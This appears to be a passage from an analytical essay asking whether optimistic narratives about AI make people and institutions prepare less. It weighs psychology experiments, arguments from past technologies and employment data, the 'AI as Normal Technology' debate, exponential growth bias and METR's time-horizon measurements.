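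Keynes attached conditions to his prediction, among them that countries avoid major wars and control population growth. He also described "technological unemployment", in which machines destroy jobs faster than people find new uses for labour, as a temporary phase of maladjustment. Calling the problem temporary could well encourage neglect, since few people prepare for a problem they expect to pass. Keynes himself, however, spent much of the next six years arguing that governments should act against unemployment.

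Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, was less careful about stating conditions. In 1954 he told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". He also expected famine to end, travel to become fast and nearly free of danger, and people to live much longer. Flying did become far safer, American life expectancy has risen by about nine years, and famines are rarer, though they still happen. Nuclear plants generate just under a fifth of American electricity, and household electricity is still metered. Strauss's son later said that his father had meant fusion, which still supplies no power grid.

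The idea that optimism causes neglect does not fit American preparations for nuclear power well. In 1957, when commercial reactors had barely started running, Congress passed a law to provide compensation after an accident. It passed no comprehensive law on the permanent disposal of reactor waste until 1982, and the country still has no permanent site for spent fuel from commercial plants. Lawmakers in the 1950s were hopeful about nuclear power, yet they prepared for the sudden danger and left the slow one. Incentives explain the difference better, because power companies were reluctant to build without protection from accident claims, while waste could sit in storage for decades without stopping them from building.

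### The current stories

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, revived Strauss's phrase in "The Gentle Singularity" (2025), where he wrote that "intelligence too cheap to meter" was well within grasp. He wants researchers to first solve the alignment problem, which is getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, and then make very capable AI cheap and widely available. He is more relaxed about work. He writes that whole classes of jobs will go, but that the world will grow rich so quickly that it can consider policies it could never afford before. In that account, the policies come after the harm, so they would relieve it rather than prepare people for it.

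The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) is much closer to a pure utopian narrative. He claims that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology created. He discourages preparation by counting "existential risk" and the precautionary principle among the slogans of a campaign against progress, and by arguing that slowing AI down would kill people whom AI could have saved.

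In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes what could happen if everything goes right with powerful AI. He suggests that it could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, with similar gains against mental illness and poverty. He sees no reason to think that AI will favour democracy unless people work to make it do so. His hopes are as large as Andreessen's, but most of the essay does not meet the "by itself" test for a utopian narrative.

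A more practical version of the hope is to get AI right first and then let it deal with everything else. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse call this a "tempting plan" that makes sense in many cases, but add that some challenges will come before such an AI can help and that "some solutions need to be started well in advance." Müller and Spielkamp quote them in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, and think that others have been less cautious, especially about the environment. They cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who told the *Guardian* in 2025 that AI's benefits for the climate alone would far outweigh the energy it uses. They ask what happens if AI helps to develop fusion power too late, or if it eases the shortage of energy but not the shortage of water near data centres.

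Leaving a problem to future AI works only if the AI arrives in time, does what people want, and finds a solution, and if whoever controls it chooses to use it for that purpose. If each of these four conditions had an 80% chance of being met, independently of the others, the plan would have a 41% chance of working (0.8⁴). These figures are invented, but a 41% chance may be good enough when waiting does little harm, and is poor when the problem grows in the meantime. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, is the worst case for such a plan, because while people wait they lose the influence they would need to get AI used on their behalf.

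### How a hopeful story might lead to less preparation

One proposed explanation draws on **compensatory control theory**, which the psychologist Aaron Kay and his colleagues put forward in 2008. According to the theory, people need to see the world as orderly, and they can meet that need by exercising control themselves or by trusting an outside source of control, such as God or the government. In-Mind's *Sense-making through science* compares this to a glass that people try to keep full, topping it up from one source when the other runs low.

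Belief in scientific progress may also help people make up for a lack of control. In *Attitudes Towards Science*, Rutjens, Heine and colleagues (2018) review experiments in which people believed more strongly in progress after recalling a situation they could not control. Passengers on an aircraft in flight did too. Conversely, if the theory is right, people with great faith in science should feel less need to act. A story in which AI has everything under control would then leave its readers calm and inactive.

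The best-known experimental result behind the theory has not held up well. In *Compensatory Control and Religious Beliefs*, Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues repeated an early experiment, this time with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States. Kay himself took part in the project. Threatening people's sense of personal control did not strengthen their belief in a controlling God. The Dutch data were about five times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one, and the American data about eleven times as likely. Americans who generally felt less in control believed more in such a God, but the Dutch did not. This failure does not refute the argument about AI, which needs a different link, from faith in progress to inaction, but it makes the theory a weaker reason to expect that link.

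Hopeful stories may also make a technology seem less dangerous. People tend to rate beneficial technologies as safe and risky ones as useless. Across real technologies, one might instead expect risk and benefit to be unrelated, or even to rise together, because people have little reason to keep a technology that is both dangerous and useless. Finucane and colleagues (2000), in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, proposed that people derive both judgements from a general feeling of liking or dislike. If so, a text that praises a technology's benefits should lower its judged risk, even if it contains no information about risk.

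*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar et al., 2022) tested this again with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on a ten-point scale. They then read texts that described either the risks or the benefits as high or low, and rated everything again. The results replicated most of the original pattern. Reading about high benefits lowered participants' risk ratings, but reading about low benefits did not raise them.

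Efendic and colleagues point out that neither their experiment nor the original one shows that feelings cause the change. A reader might instead infer that engineers worked hard to make such a useful technology safe. The practical result is much the same either way, and of the psychological explanations for the effect of hopeful stories, this one has the firmest experimental support. But the participants only rated risk and did not decide whether to pay for protection, and AI was not among the technologies they judged.

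The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen offers a different explanation. She argues that people who enjoy imagining a success put less effort into achieving it. She separates expectations, which are judgements of how likely success is, from fantasies, which are pleasant images of having succeeded. In 1991 she and Thomas Wadden followed 25 women in a weight-loss programme. Those who expected to succeed lost more weight, but those with the most positive daydreams about being slim lost less. In a later study, graduates who daydreamed most about getting a good job sent out fewer applications and earned less two years later.

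Most of that work concerns private goals, but no one can bring about a safe future with AI through willpower. An experiment on charity by Heather Kappes, Eesha Sharma and Oettingen (2013) is more relevant. People who had imagined an ideal resolution of a crisis were less willing to help when helping required a lot of them, but not when it required little. Preparation is the demanding kind of help. The experiment suggests why a hopeful audience might sign a petition for AI safety but object to paying for it.

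### The experiments of Meijers and Rutjens

The most direct evidence that hopeful stories about technology reduce action that requires sacrifice comes from four experiments by Marijn Meijers and Bastiaan Rutjens, published as *Affirming belief in scientific progress reduces environmentally friendly behaviour* (2014). Rutjens's doctoral thesis, *Start making sense* (2012), includes an earlier manuscript of the article with the full results.

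In three of the experiments, participants read one of two invented newspaper articles. Both were 420 words long, imitated a popular Dutch news site and described the conquest of diseases such as tuberculosis. The optimistic article added that treatments for cancer and HIV were improving and that science was solving climate change with inventions such as electric cars and floating cities. The sceptical article said that cancer and HIV remained hard to treat and that the climate inventions fell short, since electric cars still need energy. In the second experiment, participants instead rearranged jumbled words into sentences, some of which contained words suggesting order or chaos.

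| Experiment | Participants | Measure | Optimistic article or "order" words | Sceptical article or "chaos" words | Effect size (partial η²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | Feeling that life is random (1–7) | 3.49 | 4.01 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 106 | Green attitudes and intentions (1–7) | 4.97 | 5.35 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 41 | Feeling that life is random (1–7) | 3.14 | 4.10 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 41 | Green attitudes and intentions (1–7) | 5.15 | 5.95 | 0.20 |
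| 3 | 41 | Organic products chosen, out of six | 1.95 | 3.10 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 84 in all | Share of time factory filters run | 70% | 83% | 0.07 (see below) |

Partial η² is roughly the share of the variation in answers that the treatment accounts for, once other factors in the design are set aside, so 0.06 means about 6%. The difference in organic shopping narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

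The fourth experiment tested something like preparation. Participants imagined running a factory that polluted the air. All manufacturers had agreed to run their filters 60% of the time, and each extra ten percentage points would cost €200,000. Readers of the sceptical article chose 83%, while readers of the optimistic one chose 70%. The lower figure was still above the agreed level, but would cost the factory €260,000 less.

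Half the participants in that experiment had first recalled an event over which they had full control. Among them the gap disappeared, with 76% for the optimistic article and 72% for the sceptical one. The effect size in the last row of the table measures how much the effect of the article depended on the recall task (the interaction). Compensatory control theory predicts this result, because people who already feel in control have no need to restore order by cleaning the air. Green attitudes in the same experiment followed a similar pattern, but the interaction was not statistically significant.

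Most of the other results have a simpler explanation that involves no bias. The sceptical article told people that current solutions to climate change were not enough, and anyone who believes that has a good reason to do more. This does not explain why recalling a moment of control should remove the effect, so the fourth experiment is the best evidence for the theory, but it had only about 21 people in each group.

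Another weakness is that nobody read a neutral article. The optimistic article may have made people complacent, or the sceptical one may have spurred them on, and the experiments cannot separate the two. The title of the published paper assumes the first explanation. The British Psychological Society's *Want people to care about the environment?* (2014) went further and advised science communicators to avoid presenting science as an unstoppable force. The advice is sensible, but these comparisons are not enough to support it.

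The effect in the third experiment also looks too large. The optimistic article reduced the feeling of randomness by about one standard deviation among 41 students, but by only half as much among the 102 in the first experiment, who had read a similar article. Small studies often exaggerate effects, because only exaggerated estimates reach statistical significance.

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the 2014 article. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) gives a rough idea of the odds. It retested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, and found the original pattern again for 55% of the claims and 49% of the papers. The 2014 article is probably slightly less likely than average to replicate, because its groups were small and two of its results were marginal.

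Related studies give partial support to the idea that optimistic stories about progress make people less likely to act. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, gave 431 people an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting carbon emissions. The optimistic message made people feel less at risk than the pessimistic one and motivated them less to cut emissions. But Rutjens and colleagues describe a study by Olga Stavrova and others in which people who believed in scientific progress felt *more* control over their own lives. That does not fit well with the idea that trust in science replaces a sense of personal control. If hopeful people feel more able to act, a hopeful story could lead to action as easily as to idleness.

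The participants were Dutch students, mostly women, and in three of the four experiments their average age was under 20. Plenty of psychological effects carry over from students to other adults, so the tasks, such as choosing groceries, limit what the experiments can show about AI more than the participants' youth does. A person worried about the climate can turn down the heating tonight, but hardly anything one person does at home makes AI safer. Companies and governments do most of the preparing for AI, through committees, budgets and laws. The task involving an imaginary factory manager is the closest match, since a manager at an AI company also decides how much to spend on protecting outsiders. Even in that task, the optimistic article praised science in general and not the factory's own product. The experiments make it reasonable to suspect that hopeful stories about AI make people complacent,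 but they provide no estimate of how much.

### Headlines about AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, did use stories about AI, with far larger samples. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, which ChatGPT had rewritten from real news in the style of the *New York Times*. One group read about catastrophic risks, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing.

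The researchers mainly wanted to test the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the damage AI already does. The catastrophic headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment they even raised the rating of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points, but in the third the rise was smaller and could have been due to chance.

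One possible sign of distraction was that people in the second experiment who read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference was not quite statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests, and it did not appear in the third experiment. Participants in general thought present harms were more likely than catastrophes, even after reading about catastrophe.

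Hoes and Gilardi plot the average ratings of all four groups in the third experiment, but they estimate effects numerically only for the catastrophic headlines, because the complaint they were testing concerned only those. The benefit headlines are the relevant ones for complacency. In the first two experiments, they also asked participants about signing a petition for responsible AI, and in the second, about support for AI policies. Their published data could be used to check whether good news about AI lowered that support, but the data don't measure preparation.

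The published results suggest that people do not have a fixed amount of concern, so a new story, including an optimistic one, need not take attention from what they already cared about, at least over the few minutes the experiments lasted. The experiments do not show what happens in institutions, where budgets and legislative time are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, makes this point and contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can hide harms that researchers have already documented. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of present ones.

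### Whether hope can also motivate caution

People who write hopeful essays about AI often reply that nobody protects a future they don't look forward to. The Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership (CISL, 2026) makes this argument about climate policy, quoting the economist Diane Coyle's remark that societies with little hope for their future see no need to build for it. If that is right, a grim account of AI could leave people resigned when a hopeful one would have moved them to act.

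Hope can also be a reason to hurry, and Andreessen's claim that delaying AI would lead to avoidable deaths deserves an answer on its merits. Suppose that AI would save a million lives a year once it arrived, and that a one-year delay would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills a billion people. The delay would save lives overall if it lowered that chance by more than 0.1 percentage points. Someone who thinks a delay would not reduce the risk can oppose it without being complacent. But if a catastrophe would also destroy the good future, then the better that future looks, the stronger the reason to protect it. Hope therefore supports caution if the good outcome depends on care, and speed if that outcome will come anyway, as it does by definition in a utopian narrative.

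The evidence that hope motivates people is weaker than supporters of the idea suggest. When Hornsey and Fielding tested an optimistic message about climate change, it did not make people feel more able to do something about the problem. In their earlier survey of 574 people, negative emotions were strongly associated with the wish to act, and hope much less so. The kind of hope seems to matter, though. In other surveys about climate change, people with constructive hope were more willing to donate and to support new rules, while those with wishful hope were less engaged.

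Amodei wrote one of the most hopeful essays about AI and then, in September 2026, called for the industry to slow its pace. His record shows that a person can have a hopeful vision of AI and still take its dangers seriously. It does not show that the vision made him cautious, because his concern came first. He co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016, eight years before the hopeful essay. So far he has only called for a slower pace, and slowing down would require someone to give something up.

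More importantly, the psychological theories are about people who hear a hopeful story, whereas Amodei told one. He knew the conditions he had attached to his predictions, but a reader may remember the cures and forget the conditions, much as people now quote Keynes's fifteen-hour week without his warning about wars. Oettingen's remedy for idle daydreaming is to have people picture success and then the main obstacle to it, which makes them try harder if they think they have a good chance. Amodei discusses some obstacles, especially in his pages on democracy, but he chose to write mainly about what could go right and left most of the dangers to his other work.

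## Reasoning from past technologies and past trends

People who distrust hopeful stories may still expect AI to turn out well because earlier technologies did. Machines have never caused lasting mass unemployment, many past alarms about inventions proved unfounded, and AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. These claims are at least roughly true, but how well they support a forecast depends on how closely AI resembles the earlier cases.

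A **reference class** is the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to predict a new one. Suppose an insurer wants to price a policy for a 19-year-old who has driven for a year without an accident. It could compare him with other 19-year-olds, who crash often, or with other drivers with clean records, who crash less. Both comparisons are reasonable but give different prices, and the insurer has to know something about why people crash to choose between them.

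### Russell's chicken

In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell described a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. On its last morning, the chicken has more evidence than ever before that the man will feed it.

A formula by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace expresses the mistake precisely. If something has happened on all of *n* occasions, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will happen next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 100 meals, the chicken would put its chance of another at 101/102, or about 99%. The formula assumes that the chance of a meal is unknown but the same every day. But the man feeds the chicken in order to eat it, so each meal brings its slaughter closer. To correct its error, the chicken needed to know that farmers raise chickens for food, and it could not have learned that from more meals.

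The past is still useful evidence despite Russell's example. A chicken that refused to rely on its owner after the first meal would have starved. Extrapolation works as long as the cause of the old pattern still operates, so anyone arguing from history needs to identify that cause.

### Machines and jobs

The argument about work has four steps:

1. Earlier machines destroyed many jobs, but people eventually found at least as many new ones.
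2. This happened because cheaper products increased demand, and because new work appeared that machines could not do.
3. AI will have the same two effects.
4. Therefore AI will not cause lasting mass unemployment.

The reference class for the argument is labour-saving machinery since the Industrial Revolution. People who make the argument often skip the middle steps that its conclusion depends on.

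Narayanan (2026), a computer scientist at Princeton, gives several examples of occupations that survived automation in *What will be left for us to work on?* Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers. About ten years ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be almost extinct within five years, but there are now more of them. Translation software came close to human quality nearly a decade ago, and the number of translators has stayed roughly stable. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, add that of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, automation eliminated only one, the elevator operator. Others, such as the telegraph operator, disappeared because new technology removed the need for them.

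The effect of cheaper products on employment depends on how much more people buy. Suppose a machine doubles each worker's output and halves the price. If customers then buy three times as much, the industry needs 50% more workers. If they buy only 20% more, it needs 40% fewer. Software has so far resembled the first case. Farming resembled the second, because people can eat only so much.

Even where the argument holds, the recovery can be slow. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Someone who lost their trade in 1800 could have died before conditions improved. The choice of dates also matters, because American banks have cut many teller jobs since customers began banking by phone.

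The argument would fail if machines could also do the new work. Horses are the usual example. Railways at first increased the demand for horses, which hauled goods to and from the stations. Then engines became able to do almost everything a horse could, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. Unlike horses, people can learn new trades, own property and vote. Those advantages are a good reason to doubt the comparison, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI would gradually weaken them.

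### Employment evidence in 2026

Software is a useful test because AI writes code well and few regulations prevent firms from using it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research covering 100,000 developers, in which coding agents increased lines of code written eightfold but software releases by only 30%. They explain the difference by dividing the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can take responsibility for. AI has greatly shortened the building, but deciding and delivering still require people who understand the business and the code.

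They also doubt many reports of layoffs caused by AI. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% had made them because of AI they had introduced. This is good evidence that managers exaggerate what AI can already do, though the workers laid off in anticipation of AI still lost their jobs.

New York's layoff records offer less support than they seem to, because they don't capture slower hiring, which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say is the main way AI affects employment. Since March 2025 the state has asked companies that report mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a cause. More than 160 companies filed reports in the first year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026 only the coffee company Nespresso had, and it accounted for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers.

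The hiring figures are less reassuring. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that employment of software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. If that continued for three years, there would be 8 or 9% fewer of these jobs than without AI. The estimate leaves out the self-employed, so it may overstate the loss. *No Widespread Displacement*, an August 2026 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, reported that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Other causes may have contributed, since technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back.

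These findings are compatible. Total employment can keep growing while fewer beginners are hired, and the damage may become visible only years later, when companies look for experienced staff. Something similar has happened before in software. DeLong, in *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development*, notes that the United States had 500,000 computer programmers in 1995 and 250,000 in 2025, alongside 2.25 million software developers. The field grew greatly, but workers who knew only how to write code did not necessarily benefit.

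None of this tests whether later systems will also be able to do the deciding and delivering. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that society can choose to keep people accountable through law and professional norms, whatever the machines can do. That may well be right, but their forecast then depends on society adopting such a policy.

### Earlier panics

Another argument is that today's fears about AI are probably groundless because they sound much like past alarms about technology. People once feared novels, radio and comic books, and those fears proved groundless.

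Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, documents how similar the alarms about successive technologies have been. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. She compared many of the children's habits to an alcoholic's drinking. Later researchers asked nearly the same questions about television, video games and social media.

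Orben, a psychologist, describes a cycle with four stages. A new technology spreads and the public worries about it, especially on behalf of children. Politicians gain attention by sharing the worry, and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch, because no theory carries over from the last technology. Before they can offer useful guidance, a newer technology arrives and the cycle begins again.

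Orben's account supports the claim that people react to new technologies in similar ways, but not the claim that their fears proved groundless. She finds that society moved on from the earlier worries without evidence ever settling them. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comics for juvenile delinquency, and his work helped bring about laws restricting them. Teenage aggression continued, which suggests that comics were not the main cause. For most of the other technologies, people never learned whether they had been right to worry. Orben also doubts that the past can reliably predict what a new technology will do, because the future is often too different.

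Another problem is that lists of panics leave out warnings that proved correct, because nobody calls those panics. In 1925 public-health experts warned that lead in petrol would slowly poison the population, and the United States did not finish banning it in road vehicles until 1996. British factory inspectors described the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, a century before Britain banned the material completely. The lists may also include fears that came to nothing because people acted on them, as with the Y2K computer bug.

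The inference is most reliable when a new fear closely resembles the old ones in its subject and its evidence. A claim that chatbots are ruining teenagers' attention belongs in Orben's reference class, but a claim that AI could make states less dependent on their citizens' labour has little in common with Preston's claim. Most people who fear this loss of dependence are not worried about children's leisure. Even a well-chosen class gives only a probability, and a one-in-ten chance of a large harm could still justify a modest precaution.

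### A record without catastrophe

An article on the website of the Genetic Literacy Project, which defends biotechnology, states that "the tech apocalypse never arrives." Applied to AI, the reasoning is that people have used it widely for years without a catastrophe, so they can expect to keep doing so. This inference would be sound if the record were long and the systems stayed much the same.

Counting from the release of ChatGPT, the record so far is only about four years long. If the risk of a catastrophe were 1% a year, the chance of four years without one would be 96% (0.99⁴). If the risk were 10% a year, the chance would still be 66% (0.9⁴). Four years without a catastrophe are therefore only about one and a half times as likely under the lower risk, so they are weak evidence that the risk is 1% rather than 10%. The systems have also changed a great deal in that time, so the safe use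 of early chatbots is little evidence that agents that can work for hours on their own are safe.

For disasters that would kill everyone, the historical record has a further defect, known as survivorship bias or an observation selection effect. Imagine 1,000 civilisations that each invent a powerful technology. In 500 of them the technology is harmless, and in the other 500 it has a 90% chance of destroying its inventors within a century. A century later, all 500 civilisations with the harmless technology remain, along with about 50 of those with the deadly one. Historians in all 550 will find no extinction in their own records, even where the technology is deadly, because a civilisation that had been destroyed would have no historians.

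Philosophers disagree about what the survivors should conclude. Some think survival is still evidence of safety, so a survivor who knew the starting numbers should lower the probability that her technology is deadly from 50% to about 9% (50 out of 550). Others think she should stay at 50%, because she could only have seen a clean record and so has learned nothing from it. The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad favours the first view. A prisoner who is still alive after fifty marksmen have fired could not have observed his own death, but he has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. Even the first view leaves a risk of about 9%, whereas a simple count of past extinctions would suggest zero.

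Survivorship bias is less of a problem for smaller disasters, which leave witnesses, and people can also learn from near misses. It adds little to the case for fearing AI, because it makes our past survival less reassuring but isn't evidence of danger. Gradual disempowerment is missing from the record for the more ordinary reason that it involves no single event to count.

### AI as Normal Technology

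Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor made the best case for continuity in an April 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology". They avoid the chicken's mistake by explaining why change has been gradual and why that explanation still applies. They compare AI to electricity, so by "normal" they do not mean trivial, as they stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025). They argue that many steps separate an improvement in AI from its effects on society, and that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it.

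They divide the process into four stages. Researchers improve what AI models can do, companies turn the models into products, early users learn how to work with them, and finally organisations and laws change to make full use of them. Narayanan expects the last stage to take decades. Factories took about 40 years to make full use of electricity. Early factories drew their power from one large steam engine through belts and gears, and owners gained little when they replaced the engine with an electric generator and changed nothing else. The big gains came when they put power wherever it was needed and rearranged the whole factory around the assembly line, which also meant training and hiring workers differently.

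Unreliability is another reason for delay. An AI agent that scores 70% on a test might succeed every time at 70% of the tasks, in which case a business can safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task 30% of the time, in which case the business can hardly use it unsupervised. Narayanan reports that standard tests do not distinguish between the two. His team measured reliability separately in models released over roughly two years and found that it rose by only five or ten percentage points, while accuracy rose sharply.

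This argument does not depend on AI progress stalling, so impressive test scores do not refute it. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor warned that a weak release was no reason to agree with them either.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want society to prepare, by building institutions that can absorb harms nobody foresaw, which they call resilience. If AI changes society over decades through countless decisions about where to use it, many of its risks fit the definition of a slow-onset threat. Narayanan says that a future in which AI owns and runs companies would be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy even if the AI did what its makers intended. Kulveit and colleagues have a similar fear. A review in the law journal Jotwell notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on harms from present and near-future AI, such as deepfakes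 and job losses.

Narayanan and Kapoor used to think that AI only seemed to be spreading faster than earlier technologies because people exaggerate whatever change they are living through. They now accept that the difference is real. In the 1990s people had years to get used to the internet before they could afford it at home, whereas a new AI feature reaches everyone at once, and each person has to decide immediately whether to use it. They still think that changing how people work takes as long as it did before.

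A more important change concerns recursive self-improvement. In 2025 they wrote that their framework would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves, but conceded in a footnote that they would then be more likely to be wrong. In 2026 Narayanan described the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement. He still argues that no laboratory breakthrough could suddenly put everyone out of work. Even with faster thinking, for instance, new medicines would often still need trials with thousands of people that last 10 to 15 years.

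The main opposing view comes from the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in the same month as the original essay. Alexander (2025), replying for the team in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that AI will probably begin to improve itself in a loop within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will overcome the limits the essay relies on. In a later joint statement by the two sides, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) record that the *AI 2027* team also expects continuous progress, but thinks it will accelerate rapidly around the time that AI automates AI research. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether automated research would remove the obstacles outside the laboratory.

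One of their disputes is easier to test, because a series of forecasting contests could show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because people with good data and simple tools are already close to the limit of what anyone can know. Alexander answers that human brains evolved on the savanna, where nothing rewarded the best possible forecasts, so it would be strange if they had reached that limit. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that people owe their abilities mainly to training and tools, including AI, rather than to biology.

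Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) also rejects the comparison with electricity, arguing that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* makes a better point. If AI will gradually become able to replace people in much of what they do, as Narayanan seems to expect, then "normal" is the wrong word, however long it takes. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that is so, it is no reason to think the essay is wrong.

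### Exponential growth bias

Critics of arguments from continuity often say that people expect slow change because they cannot picture fast growth. **Exponential growth bias** is the tendency to underestimate a quantity that grows by a constant factor each period, such as one that doubles every month.

The psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the classic experiments on how people judge exponential growth in 1975. They showed participants a pollution index for the years 1970 to 1974, with the values 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be in 1979 if the pattern continued. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is around 22,000. Ninety per cent of participants gave less than half of that. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not improve their answers.

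*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* describes participants as multiplying by a constant factor that was much too small, rather than simply drawing a straight line. If the true series is *e*ᵇˣ, each step multiplies it by *e*ᵇ, but people behaved as if the factor were roughly *e*^(β*b*), with β usually below 0.2. In the pollution example *b* is 1, so with β at 0.2 they would multiply by about 1.2 each year instead of 2.7. Starting from 148, that gives about 400 in 1979.

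A later study, *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, reduced the error considerably by showing people a shrinking series instead of a growing one. About a quarter of those working with numbers gave the correct answer. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* found that people greatly overrate the accuracy of their own answers. It also argues that calculators are of limited help because they correct arithmetic but not a misunderstanding of how growth works.

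The Covid-19 pandemic allowed researchers to study the bias while a real quantity was growing. In late March 2020, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast ran three studies with 600 Americans each. The first found that people tended to think the virus spread linearly. In the other two, the researchers told some participants how to avoid this mistake, and those participants gave higher estimates of the growth and supported social distancing more. These studies connect the bias to views about precautions, which the pollution task could not do, but they measured support for distancing rather than what people gave up.

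A low forecast shows bias only if the growth really is exponential. Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants had to continue a pattern, so a low answer was wrong. A real pollution index would not multiply by 2.7 every year for long, because factories would run out of fuel or citizens would revolt. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that most or all real examples of exponential growth happen within limits, and that a logistic curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, may describe the long run better.

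The choice of curve can greatly change a forecast of AI progress. Suppose the longest task an AI system can complete rises from 30 minutes to one hour in four months. A straight line adds half an hour every four months, while an exponential curve doubles the length over the same period. The third row of the table follows a logistic curve that levels off at 20 hours.

| Months after reaching one hour | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
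|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (hours) | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Steady doubling (hours) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Levelling off at 20 hours | 1 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 12.5 | 15.4 |

After two more years, the straight line reaches 4 hours and steady doubling reaches 64 hours. All three curves fit the two original measurements almost exactly, so a person who predicts 4 hours has made no arithmetic error, but she needs more data or some knowledge of what drives the growth to choose between them. The logistic curve is also hard to distinguish from doubling for the first eight months, when a decision to prepare would be most useful.

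### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

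Those two values are enough to test the methods. A straight line through them predicts a horizon of about an hour and a half by February 2026, while steady doubling at the same average pace predicts a little over four hours. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, which is eight times the straight-line forecast and nearly three times the exponential one.

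The growth is clearly not linear, but its speed is uncertain. METR's January table gives a doubling time of 89 days when calculated from 2024 and about 196 days when calculated from 2019. In the example above, doubling every 196 days leads to about 13 hours after two years, while doubling every 89 days leads to nearly 300 hours. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives an intermediate figure of 4.2 months, using a stricter version of the measure that requires 80% success.

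The measurements have other limits. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, because it considers longer measurements unreliable with its current tasks. The measure is therefore unreliable in the range where the rows of the table differ most. A model with a 16-hour horizon also fails half of the tasks of that length, and real jobs involve unclear goals and other people, so such a horizon does not mean that AI can replace someone for two working days. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on these obstacles in their argument.

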